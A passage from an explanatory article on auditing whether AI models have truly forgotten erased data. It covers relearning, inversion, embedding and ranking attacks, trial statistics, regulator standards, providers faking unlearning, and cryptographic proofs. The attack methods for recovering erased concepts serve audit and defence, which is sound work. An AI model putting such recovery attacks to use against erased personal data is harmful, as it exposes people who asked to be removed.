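Either model's activations alone provide the shared part. Each of the next two parts is available from only one model, and the last requires combining both. The audit defines residual knowledge as the shared part because it was in the base model and is still in the unlearned one. Unlearning removed the part found only in the base model.

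This definition avoids counting information that appears only after unlearning, but it can count information from the question. Suppose $Y$ records whether a question is about the forgotten author, and half the questions are. If each question names its subject, both models' activations will probably encode the name, which determines $Y$. The shared information is then one bit, but a reference model that was not trained on the biography would get the same score. A better label is one the question doesn't reveal, such as which of two cities the biography gave as the birthplace. Even then, a tester should repeat the measurement with a reference model in place of the unlearned one, because other facts about the author may indicate the city. As with linear erasure, a low score applies only to the type of predictor the tester used.

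*Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, presented at the EMNLP conference in 2025, examines the weights directly. The researchers looked in the MLP layers for vectors that promote words associated with one concept, which for Harry Potter might include the names of characters and places. They checked that damaging such a vector impaired answers about its concept much more than answers about other concepts. Existing unlearning methods changed these vectors very little, even when the model had stopped giving the answers.

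The strength of this test is that it gives the unlearned model no hint of the answer. It also has a causal control, because damaging the vector should affect one concept and spare the rest. But an unchanged vector shows only that part of the storage survived. If the model no longer activates that vector, a user may be unable to retrieve the fact. A changed vector doesn't prove removal either, because the model may store the same fact elsewhere.

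### How fast a model relearns

Another common test is to fine-tune the erased model on the target and see how quickly it recovers. Fast recovery doesn't by itself show that the knowledge was only hidden, because the training examples supply the target, and a capable model can learn something new from a few examples.

The comparison has to be with a reference model that receives the same examples. If the erased model needs $n_E$ updates to reach a given score and the reference model needs $n_R$, the share of training saved is

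$$1 - \frac{n_E}{n_R}$$

The number of updates an erased model needs to recover a concept must be compared with the number a reference model needs. Suppose the erased model recovers after 40 updates. If the reference model takes 400, the erased model needed 90% fewer, which is strong evidence that something remained. If the reference model takes 50, the erased model needed only 20% fewer, and ordinary variation between training runs might explain the difference.

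A fair comparison must also allow for differences in general learning speed. Gradient ascent can damage a model so badly that it relearns everything slowly, which would hide surviving knowledge. Training both models on an unrelated new subject would show whether one learns faster in general. The filtered models trained by O'Brien and colleagues resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on the removed biology, which shows how slow learning without stored knowledge can be. If an erased model of the same size regained the subject within a few hundred steps, that would suggest it had kept some of the knowledge.

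Testers can also keep some of the answers out of the training examples. If a forgotten biography contained ten facts, they could retrain the model on five and ask about the other five. A correct answer about a withheld birthplace could not have come directly from the examples. Testers still need the reference model, because the five supplied facts may make the others easier to guess.

Fine-tuning tests on image models usually lack this comparison. Shi and colleagues ran one attack in which the base model guided 200 updates to the erased model. The target then returned in 61% to 100% of pictures across five combinations of concept and erasure method. Because the base model can draw the target, the updates could have supplied the concept rather than recovered knowledge still stored in the erased model. Training a new embedding on 25 pictures has the same weakness, because people routinely use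 that technique to make image models draw objects that were not in their training data.

### Comparing the probes

| Probe | Access | Information supplied | Control used | Stronger control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion with captions | Erased model's weights | A complete picture and its caption | Unrelated photographs and the unedited model | A model trained without the target |
| TINA+ | Erased model's weights | A complete picture | A random network | A model trained without the target |
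| SAE-Audit | Both models' weights | A vector from the base model | The same values on random features | A related model from before it learned the target |
| Learned embedding | Erased model's weights | Example pictures | None | The same training on a reference model |
| Information decomposition | Both models' activations | Labelled texts | The base model | A reference model's activations |
| Parametric traces | Both models' weights | None about the answer | Damage to unrelated concepts | A reference model with closely related weights |
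| Relearning | Permission to fine-tune | Training examples | Often none | A reference model with the same examples |

Tests differ greatly in how much information they supply. TINA+ supplies 16,384 numbers for each picture. SAE-Audit supplies three vectors of at most 1,280 numbers each and reuses them for every test picture. Lu and colleagues changed the random noise during generation, which supplies far less. Picking the best of 24 pictures adds at most $\log_2 24 \approx 4.6$ bits, far too little to describe a cat.

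Shi and colleagues ran this noise test on the same erased models. After ESD-x, the best of 24 pictures showed a cat for every test prompt, so the erased model must have drawn it largely from its own knowledge. After UCE, the best picture showed a cat for only 8% of prompts, although the cat vector had worked for 76%. The evidence that knowledge of cats survived UCE therefore depends much more on what the vector supplied. Best-of-24 results also need a control, because one detector in this test accepted completely black images until the researchers filtered them out.

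## An audit procedure for erased models

No single probe can show that a model has lost a concept, so an audit has to combine several tests and set in advance how their results will be interpreted. Regulators already do something similar for data released with the names removed.

### Existing tests for released data

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses a "motivated intruder" test, in which the tester considers whether someone determined to identify a person in the data would succeed. According to the ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, this intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, public records and AI chatbots, and may question people who know the target. For valuable data such as financial records, the tester should also consider intruders who have specialist equipment or are willing to commit crimes. The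 data pass if the risk of identification is sufficiently remote. A lucky guess doesn't count as identification, because the intruder needs some certainty that the information is about one person and not another.

The ICO put this guidance under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law, but its *Anonymisation* page still listed the test in July 2026. The ICO's *Consultation on draft guidance about anonymisation, pseudonymisation and research* (2026) ran from August to October.

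The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep data protection law consistent across the EU, has dealt with trained models directly. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of each of these is insignificant for every person in the training data:

- someone extracts personal data about them directly from the model
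- someone obtains such data through queries, on purpose or by accident

National authorities decide case by case, considering all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They may expect tougher testing of a public model than of one that only employees can access. The EDPB notes that measures applied to a model's outputs may reduce the second risk without affecting the first. It also warns that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

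The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in draft in July 2026, still cite the opinion. Public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). In one of the draft's tests, which closely resembles the reference-model standard, the tester repeats the anonymisation without a person's record and checks whether an inference about that person still works. If it works equally well, the inference comes from the population at large and doesn't count against the data, though it still might under the no-advantage standard.

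Neither regulator specifies an acceptable risk as a percentage. Their question is also broader than that of an erasure audit, because a model that retains nothing about one person can still reveal personal data about someone else.

### Stating the claim

Suppose a local newspaper has fine-tuned a public image generator on its photo archive and a public text model on its articles. The photos include 40 captioned pictures of Ines Varga, a pottery teacher, and one of the articles is about her recovery from a rare illness. The newspaper erases her from both models at her request. It plans to publish the image model's weights and to offer the text model only as a hosted service.

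The claim "Ines has been erased" is too vague to test. The newspaper has to define what counts as recovery, such as a face that two raters independently match to her photograph, or a correct statement of her illness. It also has to choose a standard. The no-advantage standard probably matters most to Ines, while the reference-model standard shows whether the erasure worked. The newspaper should set the pass marks before anyone sees a result. Someone outside the erasure team should write the test prompts, because if the team forgot to erase a nickname, it may also forget to test for it.

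### Choosing the observer and the reference

The most dangerous observer may be someone who knows Ines, such as a former partner who knows her age and workplace and has some photographs of her. The auditor should give a tester the same information and an AI agent with web search. The EDPB cautions against assuming that nobody would be motivated to identify a person, and expects AI agents to make identification cheaper. The tester first attempts each task without the newspaper's models, to measure what an observer could learn anyway.

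This observer can examine the image model's weights but can only query the text model. The auditor should also test what would happen if the weights of the newspaper's earlier models leaked.

The newspaper can build real reference models by repeating the fine-tuning without Ines's photographs and article. It should do this several times with different random seeds. It must also decide whether to remove crowd scenes in which she appears and articles that mention her in passing. Removing them gives a reference for deleting everything about her, rather than only her files. The public models may have learned about her too, so the auditor should test them first.

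If Ines's data had been in a large model's pretraining set, retraining without it would probably cost too much. The next best reference would be a copy saved before the model was trained on her data. If no such copy exists, the auditor could ask the erased model about similar people who never appeared in its training data. This controls for general guessing, but not for clues specific to Ines, such as an article about her brother.

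### Running the tests

| Question | Image model, published weights | Text model, hosted |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Prompt with her name, descriptions of her and part of a photograph | Ask for each fact in the article, in several wordings |
| Attributes | Check whether her name changes the age or setting of the person drawn | Supply her age, job and town, and ask for her likely illness |
| Membership | Compare her 40 photographs with similar unseen ones | Compare the article with similar unseen ones |
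| Target identification | Rank 1,000 comparable names by how much the edit affects each | Ask about 1,000 comparable people and look for unusual refusals |

The auditor should first run each test on the original model, before erasure, to confirm that the test can succeed there. The content tests should include a search for supporting facts, and any probe that supplies a picture or an activation should also be run on a reference model. For membership tests, the auditor should fix the false positive rate first, then test separately whether the model was trained on the concept and whether the concept was deliberately removed.

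If the edit left no trace of Ines's name, she would be equally likely to rank anywhere among 1,000 comparable names, so she would be in the top ten only 1% of the time. A middling rank is weaker evidence that no trace remains, because the attack may be poor. The auditor can check this by erasing a few dozen other people from test copies of the model and counting how many the attack finds.

### What 300 clean trials show

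Suppose the image model draws Ines with probability $p$ in each independent trial. The chance of no recovery in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. With 300 clean trials, the auditor can exclude rates above about 1%. A model that draws her once in 200 attempts would still pass 22% of the time.

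The 1% bound for 300 trials holds only if the trials are independent. Ten pictures from each of 30 prompts may give the auditor little more information than 30 independent trials, for which the bound is about 10%. The 1% bound also rises to 1.25% if the raters recognize only 80% of true likenesses.

The bound also applies only to prompts like those tested. If one of 10,000 plausible prompts always produces Ines's face and the rest never do, a random prompt succeeds 0.01% of the time, and 300 random trials miss that prompt 97% of the time. Someone who tries every prompt, or uses near misses to choose the next, will find it. The auditor should therefore also run a determined search and report how much effort it took. A failed search does not give a bound on the success rate, because its attempts are not a random sample.

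An observer can also succeed by making many ordinary attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts give the observer a 63% chance of at least one success. To show that the chance over 100 attempts is below 5%, the auditor would need about 5,840 trials with no successes.

Repeated attempts help only an observer who can recognize a success. The EDPB doesn't count it as a violation when someone correctly infers one employee's salary from a large dataset but can't tell whose salary it is. A former partner would recognize Ines's face but might not know which of five suggested illnesses was the real one.

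When the reference model sometimes succeeds too, the auditor needs a confidence interval for the difference in success rates. Suppose the erased text model names the illness in 12 of 300 independent trials and the reference model in 9 of 300. The difference is one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1.9 to 3.9 points. Reporting "no significant difference" would be true but misleading, because the erased model could still have an advantage of nearly four points. Narrowing the interval to ±1 point around the estimate would take about 2,600 trials per model.

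### False alarms and repeated audits

An audit of two models can easily include 20 tests. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

If the auditor runs 20 tests, a threshold of 0.25% for each keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5% or less, but makes real failures harder to detect. If the auditor wants 20 upper bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each bound becomes about $6/n$ after $n$ clean trials, so 300 clean trials exclude only failure rates above 2%.

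Repeating an audit until the model passes makes the pass weaker evidence of erasure. A model with a true recovery rate of 3% passes a test of 50 trials 22% of the time. If the newspaper makes a trivial edit after each failure and tests again with new prompts, it has a 71% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Reusing the same prompts would be worse, since the newspaper could edit the model to pass on those prompts alone. The audit report should therefore list every attempt.

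### Measuring damage and reporting the result

Erasing Ines shouldn't remove the models' information about her brother, other pottery teachers or another woman called Ines. Suppose the text model could answer 400 questions about other residents before erasure. If the reference model answers 384 of them and the erased model 352, erasure lost 32 more answers than removing her data would have, or 8% of the original 400. The auditor should also check which answers were lost, because losses mostly about her family and workplace are themselves a removal trace.

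The newspaper can then report a separate result for each claim. For example, it might report that 300 independent prompts of a stated kind produced no picture of Ines, which excludes rates above 2% for such prompts after allowing for 20 tests, and that 200 hours of searching with the weights also failed. If the ranking attack put her name third out of 1,000, the newspaper must report that too, because a good result on content doesn't cancel a bad one on target identification.

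The EDPB suggests that regulators check who tested a model, when, how and how extensively, and what the results were. The ICO recommends reassessing the risk when new attacks appear, when someone releases data that could help identify people, or before giving new recipients access. If a reassessment found a problem, the newspaper could fix or withdraw its hosted text model, but it could not recall copies of the published image model.

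### Who can run the audit

The newspaper has the earlier models, the training data and the list of what it removed, which is everything the audit needs. It also has an interest in passing the audit. An outsider with access only to outputs can test for the erased content and search for unusual refusals, but can't compare weights, train a reference model or confirm that the model available for testing is the one other users get.

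A provider can also fake success. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* reports that image classifiers passed output-based checks about 97% of the time without changing their internal representations. Its alternative test runs the original and unlearned classifiers on the deleted examples and on similar retained ones. It measures four kinds of internal change, including changes in which units become active and which other examples a deleted example most resembles. To pass, a model must show unusually large changes for the deleted examples on at least two of the four measures. The test was right in 98.9% of cases when a whole class was deleted and 94.9% when individual images were deleted, and it rejected over 99% of the fakes.

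That check requires a reliable way to read the models' internal activations. It also shows only that something changed specifically for the deleted examples, not that they can't be recovered.

The ICO allows an organization to run the intruder test itself, have a third party run it, or combine the two. A combination seems best for Ines. An independent auditor could work on the newspaper's own systems, choose the prompts and supervise the training of the reference models.

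*TrustErase* (2026) relies more on a central authority, which carries out the initial training and later certifies each provider's unlearning. The authority checks that the provider used the right components and that the resulting model behaves much like one built to the user's original request. Users then have to trust the authority instead of the provider.

### Evidence from the provider

A provider can also give the user a statistic as evidence of deletion. Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, measure how much less likely unlearning has made a text, averaged over its tokens $A$:

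$$G = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{t \in A} \left[\log p_{\text{base}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{erased}}(y_t)\right]$$

If $G$ is clearly larger for deleted texts than for retained ones, the provider can show that the model changed where the user asked. On TOFU, none of 11 unlearning methods achieved this along with thorough forgetting, little damage and resistance to membership tests. NPO, for example, failed only because it did too much damage.

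The remedy first trains the model to widen the gap to at least 6 on deleted texts, which makes each token about 400 times less likely on average. The original model then drafts every answer, and the software rejects drafts whose gap is too large. This improved most of the scores, but it is a form of inference-time suppression, so the newspaper could show Ines a very clear statistic while a model trained on her article was still writing the answers. Because the provider trains directly for a large $G$, the statistic is also weak evidence about whether other traces of the article remain.

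Cryptographic proofs offer stronger evidence about narrower claims. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to a specific model or dataset without revealing that model or dataset. It then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show others that it did a stated computation correctly, without revealing its private inputs.

*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses such proofs to show that a provider retrained a committed model on committed data without the requested items. The proof hides which items the provider removed and how many. A dishonest provider might select training batches that imitate the effect of the deleted items, so the system makes the selection verifiably random. Near-duplicates remain a problem because a second photograph of Ines from the same moment could have almost the same effect as the deleted one. The system can flag such images, but someone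 still has to decide what to do about them.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes an earlier system by Eisenhofer and colleagues that separately proves the original training, the unlearning and the item's absence from the updated dataset. Regulators or trusted third parties could check these proofs for users. At best, such proofs establish that the provider followed the reference-model procedure on the data it committed to. They don't cover undeclared copies or what a retrained model can infer about Ines from other people's data.

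Proofs of training also require a lot of computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes of proving for each training step of an image classifier, and describes the approach as impractical for large language models. *ZK-APEX* (2025) also reports that proving complete unlearning procedures takes heavy computing and memory.

In Liang and colleagues' method, the provider proves a model's test score instead of its training history. The provider commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so it can't tune the model to the test. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took under half a second. An auditor could use this to verify the text model's loss on Ines's article, but would still need a reference model to know whether that loss was suspicious.

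### What an audit report can reveal

A public report that names Ines would expose her just as a published erasure list would. Leaving out her name may not help if the report mentions a pottery teacher, a rare illness and losses on questions about one family. The EDPB says observers can draw inferences from information about the anonymisation process, and an audit report contains a lot of it. A proof can also leak information. In the system by Liang and colleagues, the test texts are public inputs, so anyone who checked a proof about Ines's article would see the article.

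Averages can also reveal individual results. Suppose one report gives an average recovery rate of 2% for 41 erased people, and the next gives 2.5% for the same 41 plus Ines. If the earlier results haven't changed, her rate is

$$42 \times 2.5\% - 41 \times 2\% = 23\%$$

An attacker would then know that the person most recently added to the list is an unusually easy target. The EDPB illustrates the same problem with salaries. If six engineers earn €550,000 in total and five of them together earn €480,000, the sixth earns €70,000.

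The audit may expose her before anyone writes a report. If a tester's AI agent searches the web for her name and illness, it sends both to outside companies. The auditor should use invented details where possible and keep the real ones on the newspaper's own systems.

The newspaper could give the full report only to Ines and the regulator. To prevent later changes, it could publish a cryptographic commitment, which is a short code computed from the report and a long secret random number. The number keeps anyone from testing guesses at her name against the code. Ines would receive the number so that she could check her copy of the report against the code. But other researchers couldn't reproduce the confidential tests, and publishing pooled results would protect her only if they covered many people. A newspaper that has erased one person could instead add invented residents to a test copy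 of its archive, use the same methods to train a model on that copy and erase them, and publish those results in full.
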